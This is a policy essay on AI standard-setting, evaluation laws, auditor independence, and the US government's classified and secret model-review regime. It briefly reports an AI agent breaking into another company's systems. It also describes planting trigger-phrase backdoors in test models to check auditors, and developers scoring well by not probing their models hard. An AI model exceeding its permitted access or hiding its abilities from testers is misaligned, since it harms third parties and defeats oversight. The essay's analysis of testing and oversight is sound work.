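Employers usually pay for the time their experts spend on standards committees. A large AI company can keep an engineer on a committee for years more easily than a tenants' association can, so people worried about biased housing recommendations may have no one there to represent them. Powerful companies can also push for complicated standards that put smaller rivals at a disadvantage.

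An ISO standard typically takes about three years. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) cites NIST's own records, in which the agency once estimated that a new computing standard took an average of three years if it worked alone and five if it worked with an outside industry group. Cybench, a set of hacking problems, was less than two years old when Mythos Preview solved all of them. A committee that had started work on a standard the day Cybench came out would probably still have been drafting it.

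### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up standard-setting by writing "zero drafts", nearly complete proposals that a standards body can use as a starting point. NIST chooses a topic with help from the public, publishes an outline, takes comments, and then writes and revises a draft before submitting it to a standards body, which can still change the text. Anyone can comment by email, and organisations can host listening sessions, so people who can't spend three years on a committee get some say.

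NIST offered four topics and took up two of them (NIST slides, 2026). *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the first full draft, and it lists what developers should or could tell the public about their models and datasets. ANSI (2026) reported that NIST would take comments on it until 16 September. The other topic was AI testing, for which NIST published a detailed outline in 2025 but still had no draft at the end of July 2026.

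The first draft therefore took 16 months, and the formal process had not yet begun. The project could still save time if committees have less to argue about later, but nobody can know that until a committee takes up a draft.

The testing draft has also become less ambitious. When the project started, ANSI (2025) listed its subject as "methods and metrics" for testing AI. By July 2026, NIST was planning a general framework in which organisations set their own requirements, and it said the draft would not focus on specific methods. It had changed the topics partly to avoid overlap with existing standards projects. The document might give the energy regulator a shared vocabulary and a way to plan its test, but the regulator would still have to choose the networks, the time limit and the cut-off itself.

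### Four routes into law

Lawmakers can give a finished standard legal force in several ways, which differ mainly in what a developer gains by following it.

| Route | If the developer meets the standard | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A statute requires the standard | It may sell or use the system | It breaks the law |
| A legal defence | It has some protection in court | It faces no penalty for that alone, but loses the protection |
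| A purchasing rule | It can compete for the contract | It can't sell to that buyer |
| The EU's presumption | Authorities must presume that it complies with the law | It has to show compliance in another way |

A statute can refer to a standard strictly or loosely. Virginia's lapsed rule on police face recognition named a NIST test and a score. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. Anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk policy, taking into account this framework or a similar one, but a power company could consider the framework and then do something different.

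Ohio pioneered the legal defence in 2018 for lawsuits over data breaches. Choi explains that a business there can defend itself by showing that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's guide to cybersecurity. A Texas law that took effect on 1 January 2026 does something similar for AI. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the generative AI version of NIST's AI framework or with a comparable framework.

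The Texas law refers to the most recent version of the framework, so NIST can change what a Texas company must do without any vote in Texas. A legislature can avoid this by naming a specific version of the framework, but then the law goes out of date when NIST revises it.

Purchasing rules are easier to change and need no new regulator, since an agency can write a test into its contracts. But they apply only to companies that want to sell to the government. Choi doubts that this is enough to change the mass market for software, where the federal government is one of many customers.

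In the EU, a law first sets general requirements. The European Commission then asks European standards bodies to write a *harmonised standard* with the details. Once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's official journal, authorities must presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the product, but they have to show what is wrong with it. A developer may prove compliance another way, but that is likely to cost more and be less certain to succeed.

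### The EU's missing standards

This system depends on the standards being ready before the duties take effect. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can't tell from that word which error rate is low enough, and the standards that were supposed to help were late.

| Date | What happened |
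|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards by 30 April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU published the AI Act, with its main high-risk duties due on 2 August 2026 |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies missed their deadline |
| October 2025 | They shortened their procedure, aiming to have the main standards ready by late 2026 |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties |
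| June 2026 | The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, approved the postponement |

*Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June, five weeks before the duties would have begun. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in eight listed areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. For AI in already regulated products, such as medical devices, they will begin in August 2028.

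The duties for the eight areas, such as risk management and human oversight, did not change. The Act's transparency rules, which require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the law as applying in part and taking full effect in 2028.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and a later deadline doesn't reduce them. But for a company whose main problem was the lack of standards, the extra time is very useful, provided that the standards arrive.

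The delay also means that a job applicant whom a biased system rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection that lawmakers had promised from August 2026. The EU had set companies a binding deadline, but meeting it depended on standards from private committees that the EU couldn't command. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". That would probably be faster, but the result would not be a consensus standard.

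CEN and CENELEC faced the same choice when they shortened their procedure. They can now publish an AI standard directly after a successful vote on the draft. Skipping the usual final vote saves months but removes one opportunity to object.

### Company tests that pass for standards

While committees deliberate, AI companies publish their own tests. Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies and officials describe these tests in the language of standards, which gives the tests unearned authority. Engineers in other fields usually agree on a standard before testing products against it, but in AI the test comes first and replaces the agreement.

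To write a test of whether a chatbot is safe for children, someone has to decide which conversations count as harmful, at what age, and how many failures are tolerable. A standards committee would have to argue about these choices with people who disagree, but a company writing its own test can settle them in a private meeting and publish a score that looks like a technical measurement. Abdu and Jacobs give the example of OpenAI, which describes itself as "leading the way in safety" and cites its work on child safety, bias and elections. Writing a test in one of these fields makes the company look like an expert in it. Because so many tests exist, a company can also choose one that suits it.

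Abdu and Jacobs's evidence consists mostly of quotations from companies and policy documents. It shows how people talk about AI tests, but not how often lawmakers have mistaken a test for a standard. Some of the quotations also have a more innocent reading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with the testing of cars and aeroplanes, and asked for money to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs take this as an argument for delaying regulation, which it may have been, but his description of the science was also accurate.

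California's SB 53 better supports their worry, because it gives a company's own thresholds and framework some legal force even though no one else has agreed to them.

Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to settle on standards before relying on evaluations, and to give the public a say in both. They don't expect this to remove the politics, since companies have dominated standards bodies too. The EU's experience shows how long their remedy takes. A company test ready in weeks can be more useful than a standard that takes three years, as long as officials treat the score as a claim by an interested party and can see how the company got it.

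### What NIST's frameworks leave open

Choi thinks lawmakers have misunderstood the guidance they rely on from NIST, which might seem a safer source for law because it has no product to sell. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation sets up a system for managing risk and identifies, measures and deals with its risks. The framework leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". A developer whose model broke into 35 of the fifty replica networks could decide that anything up to 40 was acceptable, write down its reasons, and truthfully say that it had followed the framework.

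A court therefore can't use the framework to decide whether a company was careful enough. Choi argues that adopting such a framework mostly means justifying in writing what a company already does. If so, laws like those of Ohio and Texas may protect a company for its paperwork. He also rejects the opposite rule, which would treat ignoring the framework as carelessness, because there is no clear evidence that companies that ignore it have worse results.

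His explanation comes from NIST's history. In 1965 Congress told the agency to write uniform computing standards for the federal government. It published only 27 in the first decade, mostly on simple matters such as punch cards and codes for states and counties. Later it worked hard on standards for the programming language COBOL, which it expected would dominate for years, while programmers moved to newer languages such as C. Its standards for documenting software had to fit so many kinds of project that each project's team ended up deciding what to do. NIST has since withdrawn nearly all of these standards.

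NIST did much better with narrow tasks. It could certify that encryption software worked as specified, for instance, because there was a definite specification to check. Choi concludes that today's frameworks are loose mainly because experts don't agree on what makes software good, rather than because of timidity or industry pressure. An agency can't standardise what experts haven't agreed on. This fits the contrast between NIST's face recognition tests and its efforts with chatbots. It also suggests that a committee could standardise a test of whether an AI system can break into grid networks long before it could standardise "safe AI".

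Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that standards should stay voluntary and flexible. Most AI products combine the work of several companies. One may supply data, another the underlying model, and a third the finished service. These companies need standards to know what to expect from each other, but a hospital and a carmaker need different ones. If the law doesn't fix a standard in place, users can pick the one that works best and drop it when the technology changes. Yoo also expects companies to demand reliable parts from their suppliers, because the seller of the final product carries most of the liability.

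That last argument is good for harms to customers, because a hospital that buys a poor diagnostic system will complain, sue or go elsewhere. It is much weaker for the blackout, whose victims never bought anything from the AI developer and may not know which model the criminal used. Yoo concedes that voluntary standards can suffer from industry capture and races to the bottom, but replies that government rules have the same problems. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks government rules are faultless, but it doesn't show that voluntary standards would prevent the blackout.

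Yoo and Choi agree more than they first appear to. Yoo lists five things an AI standard should contain: performance requirements, information about training data, testing methods, protection against attacks, and the level of risk the provider considers acceptable. For performance, he points to a standard for automated driving that covers seven common road situations and separates 23 qualities that inspectors can check in advance from six that only real driving can demonstrate. NIST's AI framework contains no comparable requirements. Choi accepts that software needs flexible rules, but he objects to treating a flexible document as if it set a fixed level of care. A state that wants to offer companies a legal defence would do better to tie it to requirements that a company can fail to meet.

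### Evaluation duties that already exist

A government can require tests of the products it buys before a standard exists. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US law already gives federal agencies most of the authority they need to do this. They begin with an elite law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. The school got the clause removed at the last minute.

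A federal agency would have had stronger grounds for refusing. Two April 2025 memos from the White House budget office cover how agencies use and buy AI. Agencies must test "high-impact" systems in realistic conditions before use, assess their likely benefits and risks in writing, and keep monitoring them afterwards. Their contracts have to allow this. A 1993 law also requires agencies to set goals and measure their results, and the Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan studies of their important programmes. Federal purchasing rules put the burden of proof on the seller, because they let agencies ask for a prototype first and make contractors keep evidence that their products meet the contract's requirements.

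These laws also favour tests of what a system achieves in use, which benchmarks can't measure. Ho, Martin and other researchers ran a randomised trial of generative AI in Colorado's unemployment benefits office. Staff liked the tool, and the results looked better than the office's past figures. But comparison with a control group did not show the time savings the researchers had expected. An agency relying on staff opinion would probably have bought the tool believing it saved time.

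Ho and colleagues admit that the weakness is in how agencies use their authority. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI systems that could affect people's rights, including face recognition and traveller screening, but its 2025 evaluation plan didn't mention AI. One of its systems flags travellers and cargo as possible threats. It beat every target the department had set, such as uptime and the value of drugs seized, but none of the targets covered accuracy or false alarms. The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in 164 days in 2023 but took 218, so it set its 2025 goal at 215.

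Ho and colleagues blame a lack of money and independence more than a lack of law. The Treasury has over 100,000 staff, but fewer than five work full time on evaluation. The 2025 memos are also easier to undo than a statute, since a later administration can withdraw them just as the current one replaced its predecessor's.

Their argument is convincing for AI that the government itself uses. It does little to address models that companies sell to the public, such as the one the criminal in the blackout example obtained. To cover those models, lawmakers would need a rule on release. The existing duties would help mainly by giving officials practice in running good tests.

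### Whether standards reduce harm

The break-even formula depends partly on *m*, the share of the loss that a rule averts, and nobody knows *m* for AI standards. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a contractor's report for NIST, states that there is no formal or shared method for measuring whether standards increase innovation and trust. It also quotes NIST's observation that no project of the main international AI committee dealt with measuring the effects of AI systems on society after release.

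Lane suggests that evaluators could begin by writing down the steps by which a standard is supposed to work: experts write it, companies adopt it, they change how they test, and fewer faulty systems reach the public. A standard can fail at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one. If few companies adopt it, for example, they may not have heard of it, or it may be useless to them. The evaluators would then compare organisations that the standard affected with similar ones that it didn't, before and after it came out.

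Suppose that power companies which adopt a new AI security standard go from ten serious incidents a year to six, while those that don't adopt it go from nine to seven. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(6 − 10) − (7 − 9) = −2

Two of the four incidents would probably have disappeared anyway, so the standard is credited with preventing only two. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the standard. If the more careful companies adopt it first, they might have improved faster than the others anyway. And if a law makes every company adopt it on the same day, there is no comparison group left.

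Lane recommends a feasibility study before any full evaluation, since randomised trials in particular can be very expensive. She also warns that standards can do harm, for instance when governments use them to keep foreign products out. Her report is a research plan and does not estimate any standard's effect. The EU's postponement at least leaves time to collect baseline figures for its high-risk systems, which would be much harder to reconstruct after December 2027.

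### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress are considering how much legal force to give tests of the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws.

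Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act gives tests the least force of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government would use test results as evidence for its decisions rather than require every developer to reach a set result. Developers could presumably release a model unless the regulator stepped in, which would leave most of the burden of proof with the government.

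Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug makers need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. An unfavourable or missing test result could keep a model off the market. This is the strongest use of a test and the one most weakened by a poor test, because the regulator must then refuse approval or grant it on a guess.

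The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so a series of test results could matter even if no single result was alarming. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability rule fits the AI agents that broke into another firm's systems in the summer of 2026 better than the blackout, in which the model does exactly what the criminal asks. Test results could also become evidence in liability lawsuits, for example to show that a developer knew what its model might do.

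Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. NIST's zero-draft project took 16 months to produce one draft, on documentation, and a consensus standard usually takes years. A new federal regulator would therefore probably have to begin with tests its own staff chose, as the energy regulator did, and defend those choices against every developer that did badly on them.

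## Who runs the tests and who checks them

Before a model's release, only its developer has a copy, so the energy regulator can't run its break-in test without the developer's help. The developer could run the test and report the score, hire an outside firm, lend the model to a government laboratory, or accept a tester that an independent body chose. Every tester would use the same fifty replica networks, but a low score would be more believable from some testers than from others.

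### Four testing arrangements

| | Developer tests itself | Developer hires a tester | Government tests | Accredited body tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Mostly taxpayers | Developers, through a shared fund |
| Who chooses the tester | Developer | Developer | Government, if the developer agrees to take part | The body that runs the fund |
| Access | Complete | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the agreement allows, sometimes with safeguards removed | Whatever the accreditation rules require |
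| Who may publish | Developer | Depends on the contract | The agency, within secrecy rules | Depends on the rules, which could require a public summary |
| How failure shows | An accident, a leak or a lawsuit | An accident, or another tester's result | An accident, a leak or a congressional inquiry | A repeat test, or a review of the tester |

A developer knows its own model best and can test it throughout training. But it loses sales if the result is bad, and it can get a reassuring score without lying by not trying hard to draw out what the model can do. Outsiders may learn of a problem only after something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored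 staff concerns about security months earlier and that executives had called for faster testing.

Companies can also benefit from reporting alarming results, because these make their products look powerful. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* thought the leading companies had good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", and wanted the government to be able to check their claims.

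Hiring an outside tester helps, but the developer can still shop around. Suppose a model is dangerous, and any competent tester has a 20% chance of missing the danger. A developer that has to accept one assigned tester has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it can hire three testers and publish only the most favourable report, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ ≈ 0.49

The chance of a misleading report can more than double without anyone being dishonest. The calculation assumes that the testers make their mistakes independently. If all three use the same benchmark, they will tend to miss the same things, so the developer gains less from shopping around, but a second opinion is also less useful to everyone else. Requiring developers to disclose every test they commission would remove much of the advantage of shopping around at little cost, but it wouldn't stop a tester from going easy on a customer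 in the hope of being hired again.

The largest American developers are about to adopt this arrangement. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. In December each company agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, to set minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by that same January date (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

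The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they will start a month before the internal standards are due. If they later audit against those standards, they will be checking whether a company follows rules it wrote itself. Such an audit can catch carelessness, but it can't show that the rules were strict enough.

A government tester doesn't need repeat business, can draw on secret knowledge of real attacks, and can compare models from rival companies. But it may have political reasons to want its own country's industry to look good, and if testing is voluntary, it has to keep developers happy enough to submit their models again.

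### The agreements with NIST's AI center

NIST's AI center made its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these cover tests before a model's release, further assessment afterwards, and research on how to test. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

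Developers often give the center access to versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. The energy regulator would want the same access, so that the model's refusals didn't hide what it could do. A company is unlikely to give such a version to a tester it doesn't trust, so the center's friendly relations with industry are an advantage here.

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The public has seen little of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. NIST's published evaluations include several of Chinese models and a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute.

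The center may also have been ordered to publish less. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the center in June to stop until they had put a new executive order into effect. Mahasenan's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026) gave the same account, citing national security as the reason. The Standing also wrote that the center had already published more than 40 evaluations, but NIST's figure of 40 is for evaluations completed.

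If there was a halt, it was partial or short. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported order. Because anyone can download GLM-5.2, the center needed no agreement to test it and had no American company's secrets to protect. As a result, Americans can read more of the government's findings about Chinese models than about the American models they are more likely to use.

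### Executive Order 14409

The new order moved the most sensitive testing toward the security agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. The process is supposed to work as follows:

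1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defences before others get it.

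The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence. An earlier version allowed 90 days for the review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Thirty days is probably enough to run an automated hacking benchmark, though perhaps not to read the transcripts carefully, and is unlikely to be enough for an uplift study with a hundred or more participants. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing poisons would not qualify on its score.

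The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work on the benchmark, and the NSA's director makes the final determination. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this makes one official both the author of the standard and the judge of whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The order is worded loosely, so the determination could mean the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. The director has to consult several officials. The head of NIST isn't named among them, although NIST has a consulting role in the wider design.

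Combining these roles isn't always a problem. NIST both designs and runs its face recognition tests, and few people mind because it publishes its methods and results, so anyone can look for mistakes. The NSA director's double role is more worrying because the benchmark and the threshold are secret.

It is also debatable how voluntary the process is. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes two interventions soon after the order. In mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two of its top models offline. Later that month OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one at a time. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides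 that its model is a security risk. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

A developer in that position can lose the right to sell its product, as it could under strong precaution, but has no published test it could pass to get that right back.

### The unpublished framework

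The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day officials went through the framework with more than ten companies. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House had no plan to publish it and that the order didn't require publication. The White House still hadn't released it on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and does not appear to have done so by early December.

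Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and few of the developer's employees would have access. Officials from various agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. Companies were encouraged to submit models nearly ready for release, so that the government would test something close to what customers would get.

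A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that the White House had not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so the companies were relying partly on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The final text had no public incident-reporting process, although the break-in at Hugging Face had just shown why one might be useful.

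The framework leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download and alter. This is hard to defend on security grounds. A company that finds a danger in a closed model can add safeguards or switch the model off, but it can't recall an open one, so a review before release ought to matter more for open models. One possible defence is that foreign developers would keep publishing open models anyway, and a review would only slow the American ones. The foreign models would reduce the risk each American model adds, but they wouldn't remove it if the American model were better.

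Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices on 1 September to get the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies may release products. Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House what standards it was using, according to 高.

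### What secrecy protects

The government has good reasons to keep part of its testing secret. A serious hacking benchmark might include flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and publishing those would help criminals more than any chatbot could. Leaked questions would also spoil the benchmark for later models. Developers also have to trust the government with trade secrets and with models that have no safeguards, and they might share less or nothing without a promise of confidentiality. But the Congressional Research Service points out that keeping all this in federal systems gives attackers an attractive target.

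These reasons apply to the questions, the model files and the details of successful attacks. They apply much less to the definition of a covered model, the review steps, the decision-maker's name and the appeals process. Knowing that a review takes 30 days doesn't help a criminal. The exact threshold is a harder case, because a developer that knew it might tune its model to score just below it. But the order already allows officials to share assessments with developers, so secrecy mainly keeps the threshold from people who might criticise it.

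Testers can withhold sensitive material and still publish most details of a test. NIST keeps little secret about its face recognition tests except the photos. A public summary of a hacking test could likewise give the number of tasks, the time limit, the number of attempts and the score with its margin of error, but leave out how the model broke in.

Publication also lets outside readers catch honest mistakes, such as the one they found in the reliability researchers' formula. If the energy regulator received only a one-line notice that the government had reviewed a model and found no concern, the regulator could not tell whether the model had failed to enter fifty networks or whether nobody had tested it on any.

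Secrecy can also distort competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A small company that doesn't know what makes a model "covered" can't plan for a month's review, while its bigger rivals have been able to comment on the draft. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, worried that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. This argument is about incentives, and so far nobody has shown that a particular company lost business because of the secrecy.

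### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a version of the accredited body in the table. It compares AI companies with public companies, whose auditors are overseen by an independent board. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits AI auditors against minimum standards, collects fees from developers that opt in, and assigns an auditor to each job. The developer would still pay, but it couldn't choose its auditor or reward a lenient one with more work. In the example above, assigning auditors would return the chance of a misleading report from 49% to 20%.

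Because the fee is optional, the least careful developers could stay out. A government could reduce this problem by buying only from companies that take part, though that would have little effect on a company that sells mostly to consumers. The memo also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and gives this as one reason to use private auditors. But a federal clearinghouse would be open to the same political pressure when deciding whom to accredit.

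According to 高, Google has suggested an alternative, an independent body that developers would support and the federal government would oversee. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the administration might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Both plans sound much like the clearinghouse, and the difference would be who controls the board. If developers appoint the people who assign the auditors, they regain most of the influence that assignment was meant to remove.

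The staffing depends on how many models need a review. In an example with invented figures, six developers each submit four models a year, and each review takes ten specialists a month. That is 240 months of work, or 20 full-time specialists. At $400,000 each for pay, offices and security, they would cost $8 million a year. Another $500,000 of computing for each model would bring the total to $20 million. If reviews averted 5% of the loss from a $10 billion cyberattack, the break-even formula would give

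$20 million / (0.05 × $10 billion) = 4%

so the reviews would be worth their cost if the chance of such an attack were above 4% a year. They would avert nothing, though, unless someone had the power to act on a bad result. Finding the 20 specialists might be harder than finding the money, because they would need to understand both AI testing and the dangerous subject, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

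### Federally funded research centers

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposes that research centers the Defense Department already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors for the classified benchmark. This would help with the staffing problem because the centers have secure buildings and experience with AI and hacking. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

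These centers can't take much outside work, so they don't depend on the developers for money. The Federation of American Scientists considers the added cost manageable because the contracts, staff and buildings already exist. That is plausible for a few reviews a year, but with the invented figures above, the centers would have to move 20 specialists from other defence work or hire more, and either would cost money. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would get.

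Independence from developers is also only part of what the critics want. The centers depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor might catch a technical error in the benchmark and still be reluctant to embarrass its main customer. The findings would also stay classified, so the public couldn't read them. A classified second opinion is still better than none, and the centers could start work sooner than a clearinghouse that needs an act of Congress.

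### What accreditation could check

Accrediting a tester means confirming that it is competent and has no serious conflict of interest. Judging competence requires a standard to measure it against, but Krywko (2026) notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If the accrediting body only checks paperwork, a firm could be accredited for carefully following a poor method.

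A better check would use models with known hidden abilities, much as NIST supplies peanut butter with known contents for labs to test their methods on. Engineers could train a small model to have a hidden ability, such as breaking into one type of network only after a certain phrase, and see which applicants find it. The accrediting body would know the right answer, which testers of real models almost never do. It would need a few engineers and some computing to make new models regularly, because applicants would soon learn what the old ones hid. Finding a planted ability also takes a somewhat different skill from finding one that nobody planted, so a pass would be good evidence that an applicant is diligent but weaker evidence that it would succeed on a real model.

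### Legal protection for independent researchers

Researchers outside these bodies can find problems that the official testers miss, but they may lose their accounts for trying to get a model to ignore its safeguards, and they may be prosecuted for probing the company's own systems. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access computers without permission, with no exception for good-faith research. A researcher who attacks only a replica network on their own computer is probably safe from such prosecution but could still lose their account.

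A legal safe harbour would bar companies from suing or banning researchers who follow certain rules. Researchers might have to avoid touching customers' data, report a flaw privately, and give the company time to fix it before publishing. This would cost the government very little and need no new agency, although someone would have to settle disputes about who counts as a researcher. Companies would need staff to read the reports, many of which would be wrong or trivial. Criminals would sometimes claim to be researchers, so the protection should depend on what people did, not on their job titles.

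Outside researchers normally see a model only after its release and with its safeguards on. They could tell the energy regulator that a released model's safeguards are easy to get around, but they couldn't warn it about the next model, and they probably wouldn't have fifty replica networks to test it on. Free access for vetted researchers before release would help with the timing, but developers would have to provide computing and staff time. It would also raise again the question of who does the vetting, since a developer that chose the researchers could leave out its harshest critics.

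## Acting when the evidence will come too late

Better testers and legal protection for researchers would improve the evidence about AI, but they can't guarantee that it arrives in time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger.

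More than 100 experts guided the report, which recommends no particular policy. It is an example of the problem it describes. It came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. It concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. That may still be true, but a legislator who consulted the report at the end of the summer would have read nothing about the break-in at Hugging Face.

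Evidence can come too late for three reasons. The technology may change faster than the tests do. The harm may be so rare that a practical number of tests wouldn't reveal it. Or the first case may do irreversible damage, which even perfect evidence from that case would come too late to prevent.

### Tests that age faster than standards

In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, 48 of them private. A typical problem could take a specialist days. The best models solved about 5% at launch. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems, and that most other leading models scored zero.

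The scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models.

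The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI announced that it had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists 12 corrected problems and seven removed ones. But the errors explain little of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems were private and impossible to answer, o4-mini would have solved three of the remaining 29, or about 10%. Epoch AI took 11 months to produce the corrected version, and the best model saturated it three months later.

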